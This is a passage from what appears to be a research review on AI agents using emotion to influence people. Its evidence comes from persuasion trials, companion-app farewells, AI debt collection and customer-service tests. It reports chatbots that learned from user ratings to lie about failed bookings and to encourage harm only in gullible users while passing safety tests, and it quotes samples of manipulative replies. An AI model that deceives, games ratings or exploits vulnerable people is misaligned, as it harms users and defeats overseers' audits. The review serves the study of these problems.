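As in the smaller trial, explicit tactics usually added little. On public policy, where a judge model checked the replies, 30.3% contained a manipulative cue when the AI was instructed to use them and 8.8% when it wasn't. Yet participants' opinions and actions on that topic didn't differ clearly between the two AI conditions. Of the table's twelve cells for opinions and actions, only two showed a clear difference from the instructions, those for strengthened opinions in finance and changed opinions in health.

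Replies that appealed to fear or guilt were associated with slightly less change in opinion and behaviour. Replies that disparaged other people or cast doubt on the participant's surroundings were associated with more change in opinion. These are correlations, and a model may appeal to guilt because a participant is already resisting. Still, they don't support the idea that simply adding negative emotion makes an agent more persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues also cite large experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues in which AI's persuasiveness depended more on the amount of factual information than on personalisation.

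Results in India differed significantly from those in the United States and the United Kingdom in 22 of 24 comparisons, while most comparisons between the United States and the United Kingdom showed no clear difference. On health and public policy, Indian participants were more likely to sign up for something or commit money, even though fewer of them became more convinced. Americans were more likely than Britons to become more convinced about a policy and to donate.

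However, these comparisons pooled the experimental conditions, so a country where people donate more readily regardless of what they read would stand out even if the AI had no effect there. The results are a good reason to test an agent in each country where a company will use it, but they don't show that Indians are easier for AI to manipulate.

The comparison with cards also doesn't show how much of the effect came from manipulation. Unlike a card, an AI can answer the participant's questions, so an honest AI arguing for the same side might have had just as large an effect. Sabour and colleagues did include a neutral AI, but it didn't argue for any option. Their trial is better evidence that a hidden goal changes what people choose, while the DeepMind study is better evidence that a persuasive AI can affect what people do with money they believe is theirs.

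### What companion apps say when users leave

De Freitas and colleagues looked for manipulation in six companion apps already on sale. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with the companion, and then send a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." They collected 200 replies to these farewells from each app, and two coders judged them.

In five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies (37.4%) were manipulative. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness service run by a public benefit corporation, and none of its replies were manipulative. Including it lowers the overall rate to 31% of 1,200 replies. The abstract describes these exchanges as "real farewells", but the users were not real.

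Many people leave such apps without saying goodbye. In three sets of conversations with chatbots, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell, though the share exceeded half among some of the longest conversations. If users of the five apps said goodbye at those overall rates, and the apps responded as they did to GPT-4o, between 4% and 9% of conversations would contain a manipulative reply.

The coders found six tactics. De Freitas and colleagues tested five of them in 15-minute chats between participants and an AI companion called Jessie. Each participant then had to send a farewell and got either one of the replies below or an ordinary goodbye. After that, they could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, other participants read the same replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

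| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time after the reply | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Emotional neglect ("I exist solely for you") | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Pressure to respond ("I didn't even get an answer!") | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
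| Fear of missing out ("I want to say one more thing") | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Restraint ("No, you're not going") | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Ignoring the farewell | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. Every tactic the researchers tested kept people longer, and the most effective one multiplied the time by about six. The abstract's figure of "up to 14×" must refer to another measure. The closest match is the number of messages, which rose nearly sixteenfold, from 0.23 to 3.60 per person.

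People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The "one more thing" reply made them curious, while other replies made them angry enough to answer back. Guilt explained none of the effect, perhaps because people don't grow very attached to a chatbot in 15 minutes. Among 250 participants who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and 43% replied politely. Some offered to come back later even after Jessie, the chatbot, had described grabbing them by the arm.

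Part of the effect may be unrelated to manipulation, because the ordinary goodbye ended the conversation while the other replies invited an answer. Someone who hears "I want to say one more thing" will naturally ask what it is. A fairer comparison would include a harmless question, such as whether the user wants a reminder tomorrow. Without one, the experiment shows that these replies delay people, but not how much of the delay comes from emotional pressure.

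The most openly needy and controlling replies provoked a strong backlash. Participants who read them were also more likely to say they would criticise the app to others and that its maker deserved to be sued. But the "one more thing" reply did no worse than an ordinary goodbye on any of these measures, even though people rated it as more manipulative. A company that tracked only complaints and cancellations would probably drop the needy and controlling replies and keep the "one more thing" reply, which kept people in the chat longest.

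In another experiment, the hook worked equally well after 5-minute and 15-minute conversations. The three experiments had 3,458 participants after exclusions, slightly more than the 3,300 in the abstract.

### Emotion in real collection calls

Debt collection offers evidence from people with their own money at stake. *Carrots or sticks in debt collection services?* (Liao, Du and colleagues, 2021) analysed 3,204 calls made by a large consumer finance company in East Asia. All the customers were behind on a payment for the first time and were receiving their first call. Software transcribed the calls and estimated the customers' emotions from their words and voices.

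Happiness sped up repayment and came mainly with moral appeals. Fear also sped it up, and came with warnings about social consequences. Anger delayed repayment and came with legal warnings. Combining appeals with warnings didn't speed up repayment, so a policy that switches between kindness and threats may do worse than one that sticks to either.

In *How to say?* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2022), customers took longer to repay when the collector spoke faster, more quietly or at a higher pitch. Neither study assigned collectors a strategy or a voice at random. Collectors may have saved legal warnings for customers who already seemed unwilling to pay, which would make the warnings look counterproductive. The emotion labels may also contain the errors common to all such software. The findings are useful as hypotheses for an experiment but a weak basis for a payoff table.

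### AI collectors against human ones

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment at a large Chinese online lender. The company took a random sample of customers who had fallen behind on payments for the second time. Half got calls only from people, while the other half got calls from an AI on days 2 to 5 after the missed payment and from people after that.

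Choi and colleagues measured the money collected as a share of the overdue amount, discounted for delay. By day 5, the AI was 12 percentage points behind the human callers, having collected about a quarter less. After people took over the AI's calls, the gap narrowed to 2 points by day 10. A year later, the customers whom the AI had called first had still repaid about 1% less. They were also 2.3 percentage points more likely to miss their next monthly payment.

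The company left debts of 300 yuan (about $42) or less almost entirely to the AI. Human callers took over debts just above that limit by day 6. Choi and colleagues compared customers just below the limit with those just above it. The AI's deficit reached 9 points after a month and was still about 5 points after a year. The long-run gap was largest among customers with low credit scores, who may need more than a reminder.

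Promises seem to account for part of the difference. In the first call that each customer answered, the AI's conversations were 31 seconds shorter than human callers', after adjusting for the time of day. The share of customers who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower with the AI, and the share who paid the same day was 18 points lower. Human callers could also record promises to pay the next day, so the promise rates are not fully comparable, but this doesn't affect the comparison of same-day payments. Among customers who spoke to a person, those who promised to pay were 25 points more likely to pay that day than those who didn't. The difference was 13 points among customers who spoke to the AI.

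### Is emotional skill what the AI lacked?

The lender's AI had little emotional skill. It followed a script, sorted each customer's reply into one of seven categories and answered accordingly. If a customer shouted at it, the reply fitted no category and the AI ended the call. But it was also worse than a person at ordinary conversation, and its synthetic voice made it easy to recognise as a machine. Any of these weaknesses could have cost the lender money.

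Other explanations account for only part of the gap. Human callers waited less time between calls, and Choi and colleagues estimate that this explains 1.7 of the 8.8 points by which the AI trailed on day 2. Human callers also pressured customers by calling their relatives and colleagues more often. After the company stopped these early calls in April 2022, the AI trailed by 9.4 points through day 4, compared with 13.3 before.

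Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine and less ashamed of breaking it. If so, making the AI more skilled would not fix the problem. *AI in Debt Collection* (Goetze, Clajus and Stricker, 2026) lends this idea some support. In this survey experiment, 3,514 people in Europe read a scripted call in which either a person or an AI arranged payment by instalments. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who read the AI version reported feeling less judged (2.09 versus 2.40). They also found the call slightly less empathetic (3.97 versus 4.08) and slightly less fair. If debtors feel less judged by a machine, they may talk to it more readily but also be more willing to break a promise to it.

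The participants didn't need to have any debts, and the scripts also differed in waiting times and pauses. Two of the three researchers work at PAIR Finance, a debt collection company with an interest in showing that AI makes collection less unpleasant.

The most direct evidence on emotional skill favours AI, unlike the Chinese lender's results. In *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations*, Fang, Chang and colleagues report two randomised field experiments with a loan collection firm. Human and AI collectors both had instructions on which emotions to display, and borrowers weren't told when the collector was an AI. The AI showed the required emotions more accurately than the human collectors did.

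When the instructions suited the borrower, with positive emotions for those who were slightly late and negative ones for those who were repeatedly late, the AI collected between 49% and 94% more than human collectors. When the instructions didn't suit the borrower, the AI did worse than human collectors because it followed them anyway. Human collectors didn't always follow instructions, which gave both borrowers and the firm some protection from bad ones.

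These experiments suggest that an AI can display emotion well enough to collect debts, but it had no way to detect when its instructions were wrong. An emotionally adaptive agent would have to choose which emotion to express itself, using labels that might wrongly classify a frightened first-time debtor as defiant. Fang and colleagues also found that the AI's advantage was greater when the suitable emotion was negative, which gives firms a commercial reason to build agents that sound displeased.

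Concealing that the agent is an AI may explain much of the difference between the two sets of results. Choi and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Luo and colleagues in which an AI sold loan renewals as well as skilled salespeople, but its success rate fell by 80% when it disclosed at the start that it was an AI. Borrowers may feel judged only if they believe the displeasure comes from a person.

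To find out, a lender could randomly vary whether the AI shows suitable emotions or a neutral tone, and whether it discloses that it is an AI. If emotion helps only when the AI is undisclosed, the benefit depends on people taking the AI for a person. If it helps equally in both cases, emotional skill matters in its own right. The published experiments don't include all four combinations. The Chinese lender's scripted AI also dates from 2021 and 2022, so its poor results don't show how well a current language model would do.

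Higher repayments also don't show that debtors are better off. When customers said they couldn't pay, the lender's AI might suggest borrowing from family or friends. A customer who repaid the lender this way would count as a success in the data, even if they couldn't repay the new debt.

### What the objections weaken

The objection that these choices were hypothetical applies most to the trial of 233 people. The product didn't exist, so nobody bought it, and someone spending their own money might have looked harder for reviews. The objection also applies to the ratings of the farewell replies, because people can say they would quit an app without doing so, and to the comparison of human and AI debt calls, because participants only read the calls. It applies less to the DeepMind study's finance result, because participants believed they were risking a real bonus, although in the United States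 the bonus was only a dollar. It doesn't apply to the field experiments in debt collection.

The laboratory studies measured people soon after a conversation, so they can't show that AI leaves lasting beliefs or makes people dependent on a companion. The difference between 5 and 15 minutes in the farewell experiment is weak evidence of what happens after a year. Users might grow attached and find guilt harder to resist, or they might learn to ignore it. The trial of 233 people also screened out anyone who reported a mental or physical health condition, so it may understate the risk to people in distress. Only Choi and colleagues followed people for a year, and the lasting effect they found was that customers cooperated less after hearing from an AI.

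The farewell study is the most open to the objection that its effects are small. Weighted by how often each tactic appeared in the apps, manipulative replies kept people about 40 seconds longer than ordinary ones. That does little harm to any one user, but the extra time adds up for a company. If real users reacted as the participants did, a million goodbyes at the rate found in the five apps would bring about 374,000 manipulative replies and some 4,200 extra hours of use. The objection doesn't apply to the 233-person trial, where a hidden objective raised harmful choices by roughly 30 points.

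Emotional support from AI can also help people. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier research in which AI companions reduced loneliness by making people feel heard, and the debt survey suggests that some debtors would feel less ashamed talking to a machine. These benefits weaken the case for banning emotional expression on the basis of the experiments. They also make counts of emotional cues a weaker measure of harm, since a warm reply can comfort one person and persuade another to buy a bad subscription.

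The benefits do little to justify the farewell tactics. People who got the "one more thing" reply expected no more enjoyment from continuing than people who got an ordinary goodbye, and Flourish offered emotional support without trying to stop anyone from leaving.

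## How an adaptive agent can single out vulnerable people

Most of those experiments measured average effects on fairly general samples. A commercial agent will also talk to people who have just lost a job or a parent, and emotional influence may affect them differently.

Companies can identify some vulnerable people in advance, such as children or people with dementia. Many others are vulnerable only at times, because debt, grief, illness and loneliness can come and go. Someone who normally handles money well may panic in the month after being made redundant, and a widower who would usually hang up on a salesman may stay on the line because nobody else has called that day.

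Many customers can therefore be vulnerable at some point over the years, even if few are at any one time. Suppose that 2% of customers are vulnerable at a given time, that each spell lasts three months, and that everyone is equally at risk. Over ten years, more than half of all customers would be vulnerable at least once. The real figure would be lower if the same people kept having spells, but a rule that protected only named groups would still miss many who need it. An agent that reads emotion at every turn could detect that a customer has become vulnerable as soon as it shows in their messages.

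### Targeting that nobody asked for

An emotional policy can treat vulnerable people worse without containing any concept of vulnerability. A table of values like the one in EmoMAS has separate entries for each emotion the counterpart might show. The simplest policy built on it picks the display with the highest value in the current state:

π(s) = argmaxₐ Q(s, a).

EmoMAS has 2,744 entries, 392 of which describe a frightened counterpart. If frightened debtors agreed to pay sooner when the agent showed anger, training would raise the value of anger in those entries without changing the entries for cheerful debtors.

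An invented example shows how adapting to each person can itself cause harm. Suppose an agent gains 10 points for pressuring a vulnerable person and loses 3 for pressuring anyone else, and that 5% of people are vulnerable. If the agent had to treat everyone alike, it would lose an average of 2.35 points per conversation by pressuring people, so training would make it stay calm. If it could tell who was vulnerable, it would pressure only them and gain an average of 0.5 points per conversation.

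The agent also wouldn't need to be sure that a person is vulnerable. If p is the probability that they are, pressing them produces a gain on average when 10p > 3(1 − p), or when p is above about 23%. A cue about six times as common among vulnerable people as among others would raise the probability from 5% to that level. At that threshold, about three-quarters of the people the agent pressed would not be vulnerable.

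### What a chatbot learned from 2% of its users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced this kind of targeting in a language model. They tested what would happen if developers trained chatbots on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which cost almost nothing to collect. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose existing safety training kept it from giving harmful advice in nearly all their tests.

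Language models simulated all the users. For a therapy-style chatbot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote thousands of cases, each with a person's age, job, history and character traits, and a message about a problem such as gambling, drinking or theft. A copy of Llama played the user and rated the chatbot's reply from 1 to 10. Each round of training treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, making replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second less likely. The rounds continued until ratings stopped rising.

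At first, every simulated user in the therapy setting gave high ratings to replies that supported what they already wanted to do, and within a few rounds the chatbot was encouraging them to do it. It told a pharmacist with a lottery habit that taking medication from work to sell was more like a temporary loan than theft. In another setting, a booking assistant learned to say that failed bookings had gone through, because users couldn't see the error and gave low ratings when told about it.

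In the next version of the experiment, only 2% of the therapy users still rewarded harmful encouragement. These users had traits that marked them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other 98% had traits that suggested independence. The trained chatbot encouraged the 2% in their harmful habits and gave everyone else appropriate advice. This combination earns the highest possible reward, so more effective training would be more likely to produce it.

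The chatbot did not need signs of gullibility to identify users who rewarded harmful replies. In follow-up tests, half the users rewarded such replies, and the researchers varied the cues that set them apart. When the only cue was that these users liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned to target them faster than it had learned to target gullible people. When the opening messages were identical, it had to tell users apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded this and in 20% of conversations with users who didn't.

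Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to mix standard safety examples into the training data, making up as much as three-quarters of it. This reduced the harm only slightly but improved the chatbot's scores on publicly available safety tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the problem was shrinking.

The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tried four versions, which often reduced the harm, but none was clearly best. In the therapy setting, the filter removed most of the harmful examples, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, the filtering model could see the failed booking and had been told that hiding an error was deceptive. The booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but began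 to talk users out of their plans, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

Ordinary tests also failed to detect the targeting. The chatbot trained with 2% of users rewarding harm scored the same as the original model on public tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The therapy chatbot's written reasoning was little help to an auditor, because the chatbot almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user.

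No real people took part, and the researchers decided in advance that some users would reward harmful advice. The experiments therefore show that a model can learn to find such users if they exist, but not how common they are. Similar problems appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but all the models tested date from 2024, and developers have changed their safety training since.

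### Newer models with something to sell

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) produced the targeting with a prompt instead of training. They tested 15 models as customer service assistants in 540 everyday decisions, such as whether to accept a travel voucher or a refund. For each decision, they found out which option the model normally recommended, then added one sentence to the company's hidden instructions telling the model to get the customer to choose the other option.

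The customer's message contained a sentence such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now". A matched message replaced it with "Money is not an issue for me right now". Two judge models checked whether the reply used the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure to choose what the company wanted. The targeting effect is

(increase in exploitation after the vulnerable sentence) − (increase after the matched sentence),

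where each increase compares replies with and without the hidden goal. Subtracting the second increase removes any general rise in pushiness.

One airline customer who was short of money asked about a $150 voucher and a $420 refund. Without the goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. With the goal, it strongly suggested the voucher, "considering how tight things are right now".

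Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the hidden goal, and 12 used distress or money trouble to do so. These are the results for the nine open-source models, with the tactics the assistants used most often:

| What the customer disclosed | Targeting effect | Most common tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +6.7 points | Promising emotional relief |
| Lack of money | +10.4 points | Presenting the cost as a saving or an investment |
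| Little knowledge of the subject | −3.4 points | Flattery, or appeals to authority and popularity |
| Nobody to talk to | No clear effect | Offering to be someone the customer can rely on |

The instructions that produced these figures didn't ask the models to exploit anyone. When the researchers offered the models points for success and told them to think about what the customer wanted and feared, the effect rose to 11.6 points for anxiety and 15.8 for lack of money.

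Newer models were not always safer. The newest Gemini model in the test had effects of 19.4 and 21.6 points without any such incentive. GPT-4.1-mini behaved much like the open-source models, but GPT-5.4-mini used money trouble less often than its opposite, and GPT-6.1-sol pushed the company's goal in no more than 2.1% of replies. Developers can evidently build a model that resists pushing such a goal, but a company can still choose one that doesn't. The test included no Claude models.

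Jiang and colleagues measured what assistants wrote in a single reply, not whether customers followed the advice. They also didn't train the models, so their results don't show whether these models would learn from user ratings to target people, as the 2024 models did. But a company that wants to sell something can find its vulnerable customers without such training.

### Who uses chatbots for emotional support

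Loneliness matters most where an agent is rewarded for longer conversations or more return visits. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used automatic classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional signs, such as a user seeking support or expressing affection. Of some 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. Among the top tenth, the signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations.

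Phang and colleagues also followed heavy users for up to three months. For most, the signs stayed level or became less frequent, but a small group showed more of them over time. The data can't show whether the chatbot or something else in their lives caused the change, but they suggest that a company that classified its users only once would soon have some of them in the wrong category.

In the same project, 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed a four-week randomised trial in which they used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, practical topics or no set topic. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports no significant effects of these assignments on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence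 or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes.

Phang and colleagues reported that people using the voice versions were less lonely and less dependent than those using text, after adjusting for time spent. That adjustment weakens the comparison, because the assigned voice may affect how long people talk. Every group also used a chatbot, so the trial can't show the effect of daily use compared with no use.

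The link between loneliness and heavy chatbot use has at least three possible explanations. Talking to a chatbot may replace time with other people, lonely people may turn to chatbots, or an event such as a divorce may cause both. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year and found some support for the first two. More chatbot use predicted more emotional isolation later, as measured by a single question. Feeling less connected, on a broader measure of social connection, predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

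Other recent surveys had similar findings and have the same weakness. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 439 people twice and found that continued use of companion chatbots predicted lower well-being, apparently because users had less contact with other people. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to be using them later. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions reported lower well-being.

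The best causal evidence comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers altered a model's internal activations to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", which included joking, simulating emotion and showing interest in the user. In their main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. Compared with colder versions, the relationship-seeking ones raised sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points on a 100-point scale and reliance on the AI by 2.7 points.

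People enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less over time. They rated these versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more in the twentieth. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. People assigned to talk about emotional subjects scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those assigned to politics, a difference about three times the effect of the warmer model.

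Two smaller trials also found little benefit from chatbots. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared a companion chatbot with word games among 183 people and found no significant effect on loneliness after three weeks. In UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 new university students each texted another student, talked to a supportive chatbot or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. After two weeks, only those who had texted another student felt less lonely.

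The trials show that an AI's design can increase attachment, but they don't show that chatbots make people lonelier on average. They also can't rule out serious harm to a few users, because a trial of a few hundred people is unlikely to include many in crisis. An agent rewarded for longer conversations would get the most reward from lonely heavy users, whether their loneliness caused the heavy use or resulted from it.

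OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week, or 1,500 in every million, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in their messages. This figure doesn't measure how many users ChatGPT has harmed. OpenAI separately estimated that 0.15% of users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning.

### How an average score hides the harm

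Suppose a company tests an old agent and a new one on 10,000 people, of whom 200 are vulnerable. These are invented numbers of people who receive a harmful reply:

| | 200 vulnerable people | 9,800 others | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 4 (2%) | 196 (2%) | 200 (2%) |
| New agent | 120 (60%) | 20 (0.2%) | 140 (1.4%) |

The average score improves by almost a third, so a company that looked only at the last column would release the new agent, even though harm to vulnerable people becomes 30 times as common.

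Many tests wouldn't include enough vulnerable people to reveal the problem. If a condition affects 0.15% of users, a random sample of 1,000 has a 22% chance of including nobody with it. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of people with the condition receive harmful replies, a tester would need to test about 300 of them and find no harmful replies. Finding 300 by random sampling would take about 200,000 users.

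Testers therefore have to seek out such cases or write them. Akbulut and colleagues showed the value of reporting results separately by subject and country, but distress can occur in any country. The matched messages that Jiang and colleagues used are better suited to a temporary condition such as distress. Only one sentence differs between the messages, so any difference in the replies must come from that sentence or from chance. This method doesn't require real people in distress, but it can't show how they would react.

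Matched messages reveal targeting only if the tester thinks of the sentence that triggers it. Nobody would have thought to check, for example, whether a therapy chatbot gave worse advice to people who liked red. For a trained agent, Williams and colleagues recommend examining conversations like those used in training, where any cue the agent learned is likely to appear. Usually only the company that trained the agent can do this.

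### Recognising distress and handing over

An agent could check for signs of distress and pass the conversation to a person. OpenAI's version sends sensitive conversations to safer models, offers crisis hotlines and suggests breaks during long sessions. OpenAI reported that an October 2025 update cut undesired replies in conversations about emotional reliance by about 80%. Clinicians who compared the updated model with GPT-4o on difficult cases found a 42% reduction. They agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of judgements about mental health replies, so an expert would sometimes disagree with even a perfect system.

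Screening for a rare condition produces many false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the 1,500 emotionally attached users among a million and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 1,350 people correctly and nearly 10,000 wrongly, and miss 150. Referring everyone it flags to a person would take more than 11,000 handovers a week. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would miss more people who need help.

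If 20% of the people a debt collector calls are in distress, the same detector would be correct about 96% of the time, but the agent would hand over almost one call in five to a human. That is expensive for a company that bought the agent to save on staff. The person taking over also needs the authority and time to offer better terms. Human collectors are not always gentler either, as the Chinese lender's calls to relatives showed.

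The signals of dependence are also uncertain. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, frequent use seemed a better sign of dependence than long sessions, so reminders during long sessions could miss someone who returns 20 times a day. Existing questionnaires on AI dependence also matched poorly with whether participants considered themselves dependent. Of 15 design features, only validation by the chatbot differed significantly between people who felt dependent and those who didn't.

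Signs of distress can also build up over a long conversation. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists long conversations among the situations where the company's safeguards could fall short. OpenAI has since tested "safety summaries" that help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. The company describes this work as limited to self-harm and harm to others, so the summaries wouldn't help someone who is frightened about a debt.

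### Switching off emotional tactics

A company could instead stop its agent from using emotion as a bargaining move, either with everyone or only when it detects distress. A complete ban would also protect the people the detector misses, and it wouldn't require identifying anyone. In the example where pressing a vulnerable person gains 10 points, a complete ban would reduce the company's gain by 0.5 points per conversation, all of which would have come from vulnerable people.

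Results from Kirk and colleagues suggest that users would lose little if emotional tactics were banned. People rated the relationship-seeking and colder versions as equally helpful, and they came to like the colder ones more over the month. A ban also needn't make an agent cold. It could still say it was sorry to hear about a bereavement, as long as it didn't use the bereavement to obtain a payment.

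A neutral tone doesn't by itself stop an agent from targeting vulnerable people. Jiang and colleagues told some assistants to hide the company's goal and write like a balanced adviser. Among the open-source models, this removed the targeting effect for anxiety, but the effect for lack of money stayed at 10.2 points. In one reply, the assistant compared the costs evenly, then recommended financing that committed a customer short of money to the company's choice. To protect that customer, the company would have to change the assistant's goal as well as its tone.

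### When the detector becomes a sales tool

A system that detects distress creates sensitive information. In the ChatGPT study, no human read the conversations. The researchers kept only the categories that classifiers assigned, linked to user identifiers so they could follow people over time. Even without the text, a record that someone often seems lonely or dependent could embarrass them if it leaked. People also tell chatbots a great deal. In the trial of relationship-seeking AI, average comfort with sharing personal information was 68 out of 100 across all versions.

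A company could also use the same record to choose which users to pressure. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for adapting models to individuals but acknowledges that a model with information about a user's emotional vulnerabilities could use it to choose the most effective appeal. A company can use the same loneliness score to refer someone to a human adviser or to steer them to a more expensive subscription.

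One safeguard is to let the score stop a sales attempt or call in a member of staff, but keep it out of the emotional policy, the reward and the marketing database. This would prevent the most direct misuse, but an agent could still learn its own cues to vulnerability, as the therapy chatbot did, especially if it kept training on live users. If the company also excluded flagged conversations from the reward, the agent could earn reward from vulnerable people only when the detector missed them, and training might favour tactics that kept them undetected.

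An auditor can check the agent's messages instead of labelling customers. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors to separate sales pressure that exploited the customer's situation from other sales pressure. The best detector was right 79% of the time when it read only the assistant's reply and 83% when it also read the customer's message, compared with 50% for guessing. General-purpose language models averaged no more than 62%, so an ordinary chatbot would be a poor substitute for a trained detector.

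The detectors were weakest on replies to vulnerable customers, where they mattered most. With the open-source models, they missed 15% to 29% of exploitative replies to these customers, depending on the vulnerability, compared with 8% to 16% of those to the matched customers. This may be because comforting and manipulative sentences can use nearly the same words. Jiang and colleagues recommend a lower threshold or human review for replies to customers who mention distress or money worries, but the auditor would again need to know which customers those are.

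## Why a fixed policy fails when counterparts change

A company can test an emotional policy only on the counterparts it has at the time. A fixed policy then treats later counterparts the same way, and it can stop fitting them for three reasons.

The agent may meet people unlike those it was trained on, as when a lender trains it on small businesses and then uses it to call students about credit cards. The population may also change for outside reasons, such as a recession that raises the share of debtors who can't pay. Finally, the agent itself may change how counterparts behave. Debtors who have received six sad messages may ignore the seventh, or someone may post online that the agent gives an extra month to anyone who sounds desperate.

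More varied training data helps a policy handle unfamiliar people, but it can't include a recession that hasn't happened yet. Better data and faster updates won't permanently solve the problem if every new policy changes people's behaviour again.

### What the developers tested

Long and colleagues support EmoDebt with a convergence guarantee. As the number of search rounds k grows,

lim P(g(pₖ) ≥ g(p\*) − ε) = 1,

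where pₖ is the transition matrix chosen in round k, g(p) is the reward that matrix p earns, p\* is the best possible matrix and ε is a small tolerance. With enough rounds, the search should almost certainly find a matrix nearly as good as the best one.

The guarantee assumes that the space of matrices is compact. This holds because every entry lies between 0 and 1 and every row adds up to 1. The guarantee also assumes that g is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the reward changes by at most a constant multiple of the change in the matrix. This second assumption is plausible for the average reward against one fixed debtor.

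But the reward function g depends on the debtor as well as the matrix. If debtors change, g becomes a new function with its own best matrix, and the guarantee doesn't limit how badly the old matrix can perform. The guarantee also holds only as the number of rounds approaches infinity, while EmoDebt's search stops after at most ten.

EvoEmo's evaluation has a similar gap. Long and colleagues evolved the buyer's policies "against fixed adversaries" and then measured them against the same opponents, so the 41.7% savings show how well a policy can fit a seller it was trained against. Sellers running on different models conceded to different emotions, so a policy that learned to use sadness on a DeepSeek seller might get little from a GPT-5-mini one. The experiments already included three seller models, so Long and colleagues could have tested this by running each policy against the two it had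 not trained against.

The EvoEmo paper describes the matrix as updating during a negotiation, but the update counts how often one emotion followed another in the buyer's own sequence, which the matrix produced. The count leaves out the seller's replies, so the update can't reflect a change in the seller.

*EmoDistill* includes a real transfer test. The agent learned from debt negotiations with the model Qwen3.5-Plus, against which its utility score was 72.2. It then faced three models it had not trained with:

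| Version of the agent | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.8 | 35.6 | 18.0 |
| Trained choice of emotion only | 19.4 | 44.1 | 62.1 |
| Trained choice of emotion, plus imitation of good messages | 54.3 | 59.9 | 17.2 |
| Full system | 68.9 | 68.9 | 13.3 |

The full system kept nearly all its performance against the two large models. Against Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters, it reached agreement in 5 of 20 negotiations and scored slightly below the untrained agent. The version trained only to choose emotions reached agreement in 17 of 20. The failure with the small model therefore seems to come more from the learned wording than from the learned emotions. A company that tested only against large models would have released the version that did worst against the small one.

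A change of task caused a similar drop. In negotiations over a student's bedtime, the agent trained on debt scored 9.8, while the agent trained on that task scored 52.6. Both reached agreement every time, but the debt-trained agent accepted poor terms. A company that counted only agreements would have missed this failure.

The direction in which the agent must push a number doesn't by itself explain why the skill failed to transfer here. The paper suggests that an agent may learn to push one way and fail when the task calls for the other, but the agent's goal is a smaller number in both of these tasks: fewer days until payment and an earlier bedtime. Also, the version trained on hospital scheduling, where the goal is a larger number, scored 64.3 on debt, not far below the debt-trained version's 72.2.

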